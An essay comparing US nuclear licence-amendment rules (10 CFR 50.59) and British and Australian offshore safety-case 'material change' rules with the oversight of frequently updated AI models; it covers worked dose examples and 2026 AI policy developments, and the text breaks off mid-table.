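# Nuclear and offshore change-control rules applied to continuously updated AI models

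## Licences, safety cases and the parts of an AI system

Change-control rules determine which changes the operator of an approved plant may make alone and which need the regulator's consent before they take effect. Nuclear power and offshore oil and gas both have detailed versions of these rules. In each industry, a regulator approves an installation before it runs, and the operator then keeps changing it for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence also change their systems after release, far more often, and mostly without a legal distinction between changes they may make alone and changes that need consent. Whether the nuclear and offshore tests could provide that distinction depends on what exactly a regulator approves at a plant and what there is in an AI system to approve.

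### The reactor licence

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors. A company that wants an operating licence submits a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses what would happen in a set of imagined accidents, such as a break in a coolant pipe. For one newer class of licence, eCFR's *Contents of applications for operating licenses; technical information* requires the report to cover both the facility and the limits on its operation. Once it has the licence, the company must keep the report up to date so that it still matches the plant.

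Section 50.36 of the NRC's rules requires every operating licence for a power reactor to include technical specifications, a set of binding limits that is much shorter than the safety analysis report and derived from its analyses. The NRC says the specifications focus on preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, with special attention to the physical barriers that contain radioactivity. Older guidance from the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, tells applicants to propose actual numbers as far as the state of the design allows. For example, if an emergency diesel generator fails, a typical specification gives the operator a fixed time, commonly 72 hours, to repair it or start shutting the reactor down.

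To change a technical specification, the company must get the regulator's consent through a licence amendment. The safety analysis report covers far more, including pumps, procedures and calculations, but the company may change much of it without asking. Another rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lists the criteria for when a change to the report's contents needs consent.

### The offshore safety case

British offshore law took its present shape after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that each operator write a safety case for its own installation, a documented argument that it has the major risks of fire, explosion, blowout and structural loss under control. An operator may not run a production installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

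The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, assesses these documents. According to HSE's *Safety cases*, the current regulations, which date from 2005 and 2015, aim to reduce the risks to the workforce from major accident hazards. *Safety cases* also lists the published principles that guide how HSE decides whether to accept a case, and a separate information sheet on "material change", the offshore term for a revision to the safety case that takes effect only once the regulator accepts it.

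The American regulator writes limits into a licence, while the British regulator accepts a safety case written by the operator. The operator must then follow the arrangements described in that case. Safety cases therefore resemble the safety frameworks that large AI developers write for themselves more closely than licence limits do, with the major difference that nobody has to accept a developer's framework before a model is released.

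### Why approval covers a described state

In both industries, the regulator approves a description of the plant, together with an argument that a plant matching that description is safe enough. Suppose a safety analysis assumes that a certain valve will close within ten seconds, and the operator later fits a sturdier valve that takes fifteen. The new valve may well be the better component, but the approval rested on a calculation that no longer applies to the plant. The law has to specify who decides whether the difference matters.

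The baseline is the written description against which people judge such a change. At a US reactor the central baseline document is the safety analysis report; offshore it is the safety case. A baseline is useful only while it is current. When a US reactor's licence comes up for renewal, the NRC does not re-review everything it approved. An NRC report supporting its renewal rule gives examples of why this is unnecessary, except for deterioration with age. That position is sound only if the control of individual changes has worked, because the regulator does not later examine their combined effect. British offshore operators, by contrast, must thoroughly review the whole safety case at least every five years.

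The nuclear and offshore rules each require a regulator's consent for some changes but not others. Reactors undergo so many small modifications that requiring consent for all of them would overwhelm regulators and operators with paperwork and delay useful repairs behind trivial ones. If no changes needed consent, the approval would soon no longer match the plant. Both sets of rules presuppose that a baseline exists.

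### What can change in an AI system

Chatbots and coding assistants run on general-purpose AI models, which developers train on broad data for many different uses. People use these models as part of a deployed system, and at least six parts of that system can change separately.

| Part | What it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, often many billions, that determine how the model turns input into output | The developer; a customer, through a fine-tuning service that the developer runs; anybody, once the developer has published the weights |
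| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text | The developer in its own products; the deploying company in products that it builds on the model |
| Safeguards | Measures that limit harm: training to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, limits on access | Mostly the developer; a deploying company can add its own; an outside fine-tuner can weaken the refusals |
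| Tools | Functions that the model can call, such as web search, a code interpreter or a company database | The developer, the deploying company and often the user |
| Scaffolding | Software around the model that gives it memory, planning steps, tools or copies of itself | Whoever builds the product, which may be a third company |
| Inference-time compute | Computation spent when the model answers, for instance on longer reasoning or on several attempts | The developer sets the range; the deploying company or the user chooses within it |

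Developers can change a model's weights by fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further. They can also produce a model with different weights by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, so that a smaller model may learn much of what a larger one can do. Both methods require data and computing time, whereas editing a system prompt requires only a text editor, and the change can reach every user within minutes.

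A baseline that listed "safeguards" as one item would not show that they are in different parts of an AI system. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, while a classifier runs alongside the model, usually on the developer's servers. A person who downloads published weights therefore gets the refusals without the classifier, and can then train the refusals away.

Control of an AI system is also more divided than control of a plant, where a single licensee is responsible for everything on the site. In a bank's AI assistant for customers, for example, an AI developer trained the weights, the bank wrote the system prompt and connected the account database, and a software firm supplied the scaffolding. Each can change its own part, but it may not have a full view of the others. The developer can switch to a newer version of the model while the bank's own software stays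 the same. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, shows how a rule can cover changes by some of these parties and not others. It applies to models above a threshold of training computation, and according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the total includes later fine-tuning by the developer. Fine-tuning by an outside customer seems not to count toward that total.

### How often frontier systems change

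*人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, lists several model releases in July 2026 alone. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, xAI released Grok 4.5, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, a model for agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). Meta also made a different kind of change by opening its first paid interface for developers, which let outside companies build on a Meta model with their own instructions and tools. A list like this includes only releases announced under a new name, so it leaves out edits to prompts, classifiers and tool settings, which don't need one.

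A month earlier Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), a law-firm article, describes it as essentially Mythos with certain guardrails added for general use. Anthropic had limited Mythos to a small circle of trusted testers. If the article is right, the two products differed mainly in their safeguards, and who could use each one depended on those safeguards. A baseline that recorded only the weights would have captured little of the difference.

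### Whether any country requires consent

As of early December 2026, no US law requires developers to get consent before releasing a general-purpose model. In an executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

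Some observers think AI models are already subject to licensing in practice. Within days of Fable 5's release, after reports that users could get round its guardrails, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq, and said it could do so only by switching off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that the administration had "effectively established a licensing regime", though an arbitrary one, with no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for the decision. The White House finalised its voluntary framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*,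 called the framework a de facto licensing system whose coverage was still unclear.

"Licensing" is too loose a term for what Commerce did. It withdrew a product that was already on the market, which is closer to ordering a plant to shut down than to refusing consent. It had not approved a description of the system and then objected when the system departed from it. Still, a developer that has watched this happen to a competitor has good reason to ask first next time, and a habit of asking could grow into something like consent without any statute. But without an approved baseline, that consent would not help in deciding which updates need to go back for approval.

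Proposals in Congress would go further. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the NSA access before a covered model's first release and again before they deploy it after "substantial modifications". MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. Deployment would then generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations, though the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This is a consent rule that covers changes as well as first releases. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still being revised on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *United States*, a late-November overview by Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer, found that none of the federal proposals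 for mandatory evaluation had become law.

The states with frontier AI statutes rely on disclosure. California's act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), but they need not wait for a response. On 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations for mandatory independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These remain proposals. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires notification, documentation and risk assessment from providers of the most capable general-purpose models, but does not make them wait for approval.

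China comes closest to requiring prior consent. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launching a public generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes that the CAC can take down public services that skip the filing.

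Scholars disagree about whether the Chinese procedure is registration or licensing. In ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observation that many firms now only register their assessments with local offices and need no licence, while Matt Sheehan holds that in practice regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* is closer to Sheehan's view, since the authorities run their own tests before deployment and a developer that meets the written standard can still fail to get permission. On that evidence, many public services in effect need the regulator's consent, whatever the procedure is called. The procedure applies to services offered to the public and does not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

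The Chinese rules also distinguish roughly between the parts of a system. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, by the consultancy AppInChina, says that a company must go through the full filing if it fine-tunes a model or hosts one independently, but needs only the lighter registration if its application directly uses a model already on file. Local offices handle that registration, according to Digital Policy Alert. If the consultancy is right about the practice, a company must make a full filing with the regulator for new weights, but not for a new system prompt or set of tools on top of someone else's filed model.

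## How the US nuclear rule decides which changes need approval

Unlike the Chinese filing practice, which sorts changes by the part of the system affected, the American reactor rule, 10 CFR 50.59, sorts them by their effect on the safety analysis report. Engineers apply the same tests to a pump, an operating procedure and a computer calculation. The current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets a licensee make a change without a licence amendment only if the change does not require an amendment to the technical specifications and does not meet any of the eight criteria in paragraph (c)(2).

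The licensee applies these tests to its own proposal after its engineers have concluded that the change is safe and will work. *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, therefore treats the rule as a threshold for regulatory review rather than a final verdict on safety, so a safe change can still need the regulator's approval.

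### Which rule governs the change

An engineer first checks whether a more specific regulation covers the change, because 50.59 does not apply where another regulation sets its own criteria. Security plans, emergency plans, quality assurance programmes and the methods for analysing a loss-of-coolant accident are all covered by such regulations. Many plants also have a licence condition that lets them change their fire protection programme as long as the reactor could still shut down safely in a fire. Several of these rules can apply to a single project, each covering one aspect of it.

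Maintenance is also outside 50.59. The NRC's guide for inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), identifies maintenance as work after which the plant returns to its previous configuration. A temporary alteration that supports maintenance still needs a 50.59 review if the licensee expects to leave it in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power.

NRC staff worried that licensees would stretch this exemption. Pietrangelo (1999), the institute's licensing director, sent the agency a table of staff comments on an earlier draft of the guidelines, with the institute's replies. The staff had objected to letting licensees connect new equipment to an emergency power circuit and call it maintenance on the circuit, or load a new type of fuel and call it maintenance on the core. The institute revised the draft to exclude both from the exemption.

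The engineer also checks the technical specifications. If any would have to change, the licensee applies for an amendment under section 50.90 and doesn't need to work through the eight criteria.

### Screening

Most proposals that reach this point are small, and the engineer next decides whether they need a full evaluation at all. The rule defines a "change" as a modification, addition or removal that affects one of the following:

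- a design function, meaning something that equipment must do for the safety analysis to hold
- the method of performing or controlling that function
- an evaluation that demonstrates that the equipment will accomplish its function

The last item means that a licensee can make a "change" without modifying the plant, by altering a calculation in the safety analysis report. Changes to procedures also count, including changes to the operator response times that the report assumes. If the analysis assumes that an operator will start a pump within twenty minutes, a new procedure that allows thirty is a change.

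In practice, the engineer looks for adverse effects. A change that has no effect on a design function, or only a beneficial one, needs no full evaluation. Replacing a worn component with an exact equivalent normally falls into this group. A change needs full evaluation if it makes equipment less capable or less reliable, if it takes the plant outside the range that the safety analysis covers, or if the engineer can't rule out an adverse effect.

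Indirect effects make changes hard to screen. For example, adding heat to an ordinary cooling system may leave too little cooling for safety equipment that shares it. The NRC warns inspectors that an engineer who screens a change only by searching the safety analysis report for the component's name may miss these effects. It also does not accept "this equipment isn't safety-related" as sufficient reason to screen out a change to equipment described in the report.

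Screening also depends on what the licensee counts as one change. The NRC expects licensees to review each change separately unless several are linked and cannot function apart. Otherwise, a licensee could combine a harmful change with a helpful one and report that together they had no adverse effect.

### The eight criteria

A proposal that does not screen out goes through all eight criteria. Meeting any one of them is enough to require a licence amendment.

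| Criterion | The licensee needs an amendment if the change would | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | Make an accident in the safety analysis report more than minimally more frequent | The report analyses a fixed set of accidents, such as a pipe break |
| (ii) | Make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely | For example, a standby pump that fails to start more often |
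| (iii) | More than minimally increase the consequences of an accident in the report | Consequences are radiation doses to the public or to control room operators |
| (iv) | More than minimally increase the consequences of an equipment malfunction in the report | Engineers use the same dose measure |
| (v) | Create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the report | The original analysis contains nothing to compare it with |
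| (vi) | Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report | A new cause with an old result does not count |
| (vii) | Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | The barriers are the fuel cladding, the reactor coolant system and the containment building |
| (viii) | Depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes | This covers the calculation, even when the plant itself stays the same |

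Criteria (i) to (iv) compare amounts, while (v) and (vi) concern things the original analysis left out. Suppose a new controller for the reactor's water supply can fail for reasons the old one could not. If its failures still leave the water at maximum flow, at minimum flow or stuck where it was, and the original analysis covers those outcomes, then criterion (vi) is not met. An outcome the analysis does not cover would meet it, even if the engineer thought that outcome very unlikely to do much harm.

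Under criterion (vii), a licensee needs consent even to change the limit itself, so it matters which parameters count as limits. NRC staff wanted the guidelines to list more of them, including fuel burn-up, a measure of how much energy the fuel has already produced. The institute answered that burn-up is secondary because it affects the gas pressure inside a fuel rod, and that pressure directly affects whether the cladding holds. On this reading, a licensee can raise the burn-up limit without needing consent under criterion (vii) as long as the pressure stays within its own limit.

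Each criterion applies separately, so a licensee can't justify a higher accident frequency by pointing to a lower dose, even if the combined risk, measured as probability multiplied by harm, would fall. That trade requires a judgement about overall safety, which only the NRC can make under 50.59.

### Records and waiting for consent

When a change meets none of the criteria, the licensee may proceed once it has written an evaluation explaining why the change does not need an amendment. At least every 24 months, the licensee sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises its evaluation. The NRC may therefore first hear of a change from the licensee nearly two years after it took effect, although inspectors can examine evaluations sooner. The licensee keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years.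 A proposal that screens out isn't a "change" as the rule defines it, so the licensee does not have to evaluate it in writing or report it.

When a change meets a criterion, the licensee must obtain the amendment before "implementing" the change. Because large modifications can take years, commenters on the 1999 revision asked whether licensees could install new equipment while they waited. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that announced the revised rule, says that a licensee may install and test the equipment at its own risk, provided that the installation and testing don't themselves need approval, but may not put it into use before obtaining the amendment. For AI, the comparable distinction would be between training a new version and deploying it.

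### From "unreviewed safety question" to "minimal increase"

The rule dates from 1962, and its criteria were much stricter before 1999. Until then, a licensee needed consent for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change involved such a question if, among other things, the probability or consequences of an analysed accident "may be increased". Read literally, that covers any possible increase, however small.

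Many licensees did not read the rule literally and relied on NSAC-125, a 1989 guide that was more lenient about small increases. NRC staff (1997) thought the guide's evaluation process was generally sound but could not endorse the guide, because parts of it were inconsistent with the rule's wording. The dispute over how to interpret the rule became acute in 1996. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, licensees had been sending the NRC lengthy applications for changes with little or no impact, and had withdrawn some beneficial changes after learning they would need an amendment. The institute was arguing for more freedom for its members, so its account isn't neutral, but the commissioners accepted its main point. In March 1998 they directed their staff to draft a rule that would allow "minimal increases" without NRC approval.

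Most of the public comments came from the industry. Of the 60 organisations and individuals who responded, 35 were utilities with power reactors and six were private individuals. Forty of the responses endorsed the institute's position. The draft that NRC staff (1999) discussed had split the old compound test into seven criteria, and the final rule has eight. Criteria (vii) and (viii) replaced an older test that required a licensee to get approval before reducing the "margin of safety" behind a technical specification.

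The commissioners also abolished the term "unreviewed safety question", which people had mistaken for a finding that a change was dangerous. It meant only that the NRC should review the change first. AI proposals that use phrases like "substantial modification" or "significant risk" could have the same problem, because a developer may resist a label that sounds like an admission of danger.

### How much is minimal

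The rule contains no figure for a minimal increase. Licensees take their figures from the institute's guidelines, NEI 96-07. The NRC endorsed these guidelines in November 2000 in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, its Regulatory Guide 1.187. A licensee must still check that an example in the guidelines fits its own plant, and it may use another method if the NRC finds that method acceptable. NRC records list a third revision of the guide in June 2021.

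The final draft of the guidelines, which the institute submitted in February 2000 and revised again before the endorsement, sets these thresholds:

- **Accident frequency, criterion (i).** An increase is minimal if it is no more than 10 per cent, or if the accident remains rarer than about one in a million per year.
- **Malfunction likelihood, criterion (ii).** An increase is more than minimal if the likelihood rises by more than a factor of two.
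- **Dose, criteria (iii) and (iv).** An increase is minimal if it uses up no more than 10 per cent of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. The new dose must also stay within the NRC's review guideline for that accident, which is often far below the limit.

The factor-of-two limit applies at a lower level of the plant than the 10 per cent limit, so it is less generous than it sounds. NRC staff called a factor of two reasonable for a component and then asked which level it should apply to. If a licensee changes a circuit breaker on an emergency diesel generator, for example, the limit could apply to the breaker, the generator or the whole emergency power system. The institute answered that it should apply at the level of the change, which here is the breaker. If the whole emergency power system became twice as likely to fail, the frequency of losing all power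 at the plant would probably rise by more than 10 per cent, and the change would then need approval under criterion (i).

Engineers use the thresholds for frequency and likelihood only when they have calculated a figure, which they usually haven't. Otherwise, they rely on engineering judgement, precedent and whether the modified equipment still meets the applicable design standards. Some changes need approval without any calculation, such as those that reduce redundancy (the number of spare systems) or make those systems less independent of one another.

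For all these comparisons, the NRC looks for an increase that is "discernible" and attributable to the change. If the effect is so small, or the uncertainty so large, that an engineer cannot reasonably conclude that the frequency has changed, the increase counts as negligible. During the full evaluation, doubt about an increase in frequency or likelihood therefore counts in favour of going ahead, whereas doubt about an adverse effect during screening sends the proposal on to full evaluation.

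This reading is defensible for reactors, because engineers have decades of failure data and the equipment must meet design standards regardless of the calculated result. It would be far more permissive where measurements are noisy and no such standards exist, as with many tests of AI models. A developer could fail to discern an increase because its test was weak.

### A worked example

In this example, the sturdier valve described earlier would seal the ventilation duct of a building where workers handle spent fuel. It closes in fifteen seconds, but the safety analysis report assumes ten. The valve is invented, but the dose figures come from the guidelines.

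No regulation more specific than this rule covers the valve, and no technical specification sets its closing time. The work isn't maintenance, since the plant will end up with a different valve. The new valve closes more slowly, which adversely affects its design function, so the proposal needs a full evaluation even though it is a better-made valve.

The relevant accident is one in which workers damage a fuel assembly while moving it and some radioactive iodine escapes before the valve closes. The current calculated dose to the thyroid of a person at the site boundary is 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose). With the slower valve it would be 70 rem. The regulatory limit is 300 rem, and the NRC's review guideline for this accident is 75 rem. The permitted increase is

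0.10 × (300 − 50) = 25 rem.

The actual increase is 20 rem, and the new dose is below 75 rem. The change passes criterion (iii).

At a second plant, the calculated dose would rise from 25 rem to 65 rem. The permitted increase there is 0.10 × (300 − 25) = 27.5 rem and the actual increase is 40 rem, so the second licensee needs approval, even though its plant would end up with a lower dose than the first. This is because the rule is meant to preserve the basis for the NRC's decision to license each plant, which for the second plant was an analysis showing 25 rem, far below 65 rem.

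The allowance also shrinks as a plant approaches its limit. In one example from the guidelines, the calculated dose to control room operators after an accident is 4 rem, and the limit is 5 rem. The permitted increase is 0.1 rem, so a rise to 4.5 rem needs approval even though it is within the limit.

The first licensee still has to consider the other criteria. The sturdier valve may fail less often, which satisfies criterion (ii), but the change would still have needed approval if the dose had risen too far. Criterion (vi) might still require approval. If the old valve closed whenever it lost power and the new one stays where it is, the licensee needs approval regardless of the calculated dose, unless the safety analysis report already covers a duct left open by a power failure.

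If the change passes, the licensee writes the evaluation and installs the valve. The next engineer to propose a change that affects this accident starts from 70 rem, because the baseline includes changes already made under 50.59. Small increases can therefore accumulate.

### Why the comparison must use one method

The example assumed that the engineer calculated both doses in the same way. Suppose instead that the method in the safety analysis report gives 50 rem for the old valve, while a newer computer program gives 25 rem for the old valve and 40 rem for the slower one. Using the newer program for both valves shows that the slower valve adds 15 rem. Comparing the 50 rem from the old method with the 40 rem from the new program would instead show a decrease of 10 rem, entirely because the method changed.

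In a 1997 paper that the NRC cites in its proposed revision of July 2026, NRC staff argued that comparing the results of two different methods is not a valid way to decide whether a change needs approval. A licensee that wants to use a new method must first have a valid one, such as one the NRC has approved, and then apply it to the plant both with and without the change.

Criterion (viii) protects that comparison by controlling the method. Under the rule's definition, a licensee departs from a method if it changes any element of it, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or if it switches to a different method that the NRC has not approved for the intended application.

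The term "conservative" can mislead here. A changed calculation gives a conservative result if it puts the plant closer to its limit, and the licensee may adopt such a change without approval. If the change shows more margin below the limit, the licensee generally needs approval. Otherwise it could recalculate to show more margin, then use up that margin with a physical change to the plant. The 1999 rule left licensees "only a small degree of flexibility" for calculation changes that increase the margin.

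"Essentially the same" is narrow too. In an example from NRC staff, engineers run a method on a workstation instead of a mainframe, and the results differ by less than 1 per cent, which is within the margin of error for that type of calculation. The staff also pressed the institute on methods that the safety analysis report names but doesn't describe in detail. The institute accepted that a computer program is part of the baseline if the report says it was used for a particular analysis. A licensee can still update the program without a full evaluation if it stays within the constraints the NRC set when it reviewed the method.

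AI developers often revise their tests, grading software and scaffolding between versions of a model. A lower score for dangerous capability may then reflect those revisions more than the new model.

### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations, and in July 2026 the agency proposed changes to 50.59 as part of that work. The proposal would give licensees another way to satisfy criteria (i) and (ii) and would relax criterion (viii). The 1999 criteria remain in force until a final rule replaces them.

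For criteria (i) and (ii), a licensee could use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure rates of many components to estimate how often the whole plant would have a serious accident. Its outputs include core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core, and large early release frequency, the expected number per year that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. The licensee's model would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the NRC would have to have found it acceptable in an earlier application. Licensees could also continue to use engineering judgement instead.

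The numerical limits appear in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the independent experts who advise the NRC.

| Measure, per reactor per year | Largest increase from one change | Largest total for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | Below 5 in 10 million | Below 1 in 10,000 |
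| Large early release frequency | Below 5 in 100 million | Below 1 in 100,000 |

These limits apply to the whole plant, whereas the existing 10 per cent limit applies to one type of accident. Suppose a change doubles the frequency of a fairly common fault that other systems nearly always control. The change needs NRC approval under the existing limit, but might not under the proposal if it adds almost nothing to the frequency of core damage. That fits the purpose of the rule if the risk model represents the other systems correctly. If the model omits a way in which those systems could fail together, the licensee will have approved a change that would have needed NRC approval under the simpler test.

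The proposal tries to guard against this by requiring the licensee to maintain safety margins and defence in depth, which means having several independent protections so that no single failure leads to disaster. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the approach but found little guidance on how a licensee should decide whether it has met this requirement. The draft guide mostly tells the licensee to document and justify its conclusion. NRC staff currently check such judgements when they review amendment applications, but under the new route the licensee would make them alone. The committee therefore recommended that early audits and inspections focus on these "self-approvals".

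The proposal would also let a licensee change a method of evaluation without review, provided it makes the change under a programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification that the NRC has approved for that method, and the new version meets the programme's standards for credibility. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, validation compares its predictions with measurements, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the answer could be. The NRC argues that computing has advanced so far since the original analyses that criterion (viii) now discourages licensees from adopting better tools. It rejected a single generic programme because reactor designs and the physics involved vary too much.

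The regulator would thus approve the process a licensee uses to establish trust in its calculations, instead of approving each calculation method. The proposal cites the US Food and Drug Administration as the most prominent example of a regulator moving in this direction. The agency issued guidance on the credibility of computer models in 2023.

The NRC and its advisory committee disagree somewhat about who would benefit. The NRC expects the change to help new reactor designs in particular, since their operators could refine their methods with operating data without going through repeated reviews. The committee thinks established vendors are more likely to use it, because new designs lack the operating experience and test data needed to validate a model. Both may be right if new designs gain little until they have run for some years. AI developers are more like the operators of new designs,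 because they revise their tests constantly and have few records of real accidents to validate them against.

Some newer reactors already have another option. In a June 2026 notice, NRC (2026) accepted an industry method, NEI 22-05, as an alternative to the 50.59 criteria. The method is risk-informed, does not assume a particular reactor technology, and accompanies a licensing method that the industry developed for advanced designs.

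### Licence Condition 22 in Britain

In Britain, nuclear site licensees write their own arrangements for controlling modifications and experiments that may affect safety, instead of applying a legal list like the eight US criteria. This is required by Licence Condition 22, one of the standard conditions that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches to every nuclear site licence. The licensee must classify each modification or experiment by its safety significance. ONR can require the licensee to submit its arrangements for approval, after which the licensee may not alter them without ONR's agreement. The licensee must also document why a modification is safe and, where appropriate, divide the work into stages. ONR can require the licensee to get its consent before starting the work or moving to the next stage.

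British licensees usually classify a modification by how serious the radiological consequences could be if they designed it or carried it out badly. Modifications in the highest category go to independent assessors, the licensee's nuclear safety committee and normally ONR, while the licensee handles the lowest category internally. The slower valve in the worked example could fall into a high category even if the calculated dose hardly changed, because a valve that failed to close at all might expose people to a large dose. An American engineer mainly estimates what the change will do if the analysis is correct, while the British classification also allows for the analysis being wrong.

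## How offshore regulators decide that a change is material

British offshore operators classify their own changes, as British nuclear licensees do under Licence Condition 22. They need consent for a "material" change, under the procedure in regulation 24 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The regulations contain no general definition of "material", so operators and the regulator work from guidance and from the argument in each installation's safety case.

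### Regulation 24

The operator of a production installation, such as an oil platform, must revise its safety case "when appropriate" and whenever the regulator directs it to. The owner of any other installation, such as a mobile drilling rig, has the same duty. A material change to the installation always makes a revision appropriate, so neither can avoid asking for consent by altering the installation and leaving the safety case unchanged.

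A revision that makes a material change has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The operator must submit a version of the safety case with the proposed revisions clearly marked at least three months before it intends to make them. The notice period is six weeks for a combined operation, in which installations work together in a way that could affect the risk on any of them. The regulator can agree to shorter notice. For oil and gas, the regulator is HSE acting jointly with the Secretary of State.

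If the three months pass without a decision, the operator still has to wait. HSE's guide for inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, explains that HSE aims to finish within the notice period but isn't legally required to. According to HSE's internal timetable, the *Framework Diagram* (2021), an assessment manager initially reviews the submission in the first fifteen days and can return it if it is unlikely to be accepted. Specialists then assess the revisions and raise issues with the operator, and HSE decides by about day 90. The specialists don't have to reassess information that HSE has already accepted.

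As at American reactors, the operator may start work on a major modification before it has consent, but under the inspectors' guide it may not run the installation with the modification in use until consent is given.

Under Regulation 24, moving a production installation to a new location or converting it to a non-production use is always a material change. Drilling a well never is, because wells have a separate notification procedure, under which the company may not start drilling if the regulator objects.

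### What counts as the basis for acceptance

HSE published a two-page explanation of the term, *Material change to a safety case* (2011), because some operators were still having difficulty deciding which changes were material. It defines a material change as one that is likely to change the basis on which HSE accepted the original safety case. The examples fall into two groups. Some changes affect the risk of a major accident, or the controls on it, directly:

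- modifications or repairs to the structure, plant or equipment
- an increase in hydrocarbon inventory, meaning the amount of oil and gas on the installation
- new technology, new processes or more complex operations
- new types of combined operation, or new activities connected with the installation
- new operational risk controls

Others affect them indirectly:

- a new owner or operator that brings a different management system
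- a major change of contractor
- use of the installation or its components beyond their original design life

The list includes new risk controls, even though operators normally introduce them to make an installation safer. A change is material if it merits a reappraisal of the risk controls, even if the reappraisal leads to no adjustments. An operator therefore can't show that a change is immaterial by reappraising the existing controls and finding them good enough.

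The inspectors' guide, which sets out what HSE looks for in a safety case, helps define the "basis" of an acceptance. The case must contain the required facts, and its demonstrations must not be deficient. A demonstration is deficient if the management system is unlikely to keep the operator within the law, if the study of hazards is too weak to support decisions about risk, or if the operator could reasonably do more to reduce the risk. When HSE accepts a case, it accepts a reasoned argument. It does not verify the information, and acceptance does not mean that the installation is safe. A change to the basis is therefore one that could undermine the argument.

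HSE's 2011 explanation also includes a broader test, under which a revision is likely to be material in practice if it has the "potential to affect" major accident risks or their controls. Replacing almost any valve on a gas line has that potential, yet few such replacements would undermine the safety argument for the whole platform. The newer official guidance, which the trade body Offshore Energies UK quotes in its *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change to a safety*, repeats the test about the basis for acceptance and refers to physical and management changes "of sufficient significance". That wording favours the narrower reading, but the operator still has to judge what is significant.

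HSE wrote both the 2011 explanation and the inspectors' guide under the 2005 regulations. Those regulations now apply only in internal waters such as estuaries, according to *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015), HSE's page for its guidance on the newer regulations. The quotation from that guidance shows that the newer regulations kept the central test.

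### The operator decides first

The operator first decides whether a change is material, and HSE encourages it to discuss doubtful cases beforehand. HSE may challenge the decision, call in the safety case for inspection at any time, or direct the operator to revise it. If HSE directs a revision, the 2015 regulations require it to explain why the revision is necessary and to allow at least 28 days. If HSE doesn't accept the revision, it may suspend the safety case, and the operator must then stop running the installation until HSE lifts the suspension.

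These powers are strong, but HSE can use them only once it notices a problem. Regulation 24 does not require operators to submit revisions they consider immaterial, whereas American reactor licensees report at least every 24 months on the changes they have evaluated. HSE receives a summary of each five-yearly review, but between reviews it depends mainly on inspection and on operators asking for advice.

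### The triggers in Australia and Norway

Australia's current rules, the *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024*, took effect on 12 June 2025. They also rely on safety cases, but section 2.30 lists the circumstances in which an operator must submit a revised one. The examples below come from *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025), published by the regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA).

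| The operator must submit a revised case if | NOPSEMA's example |
|---|---|
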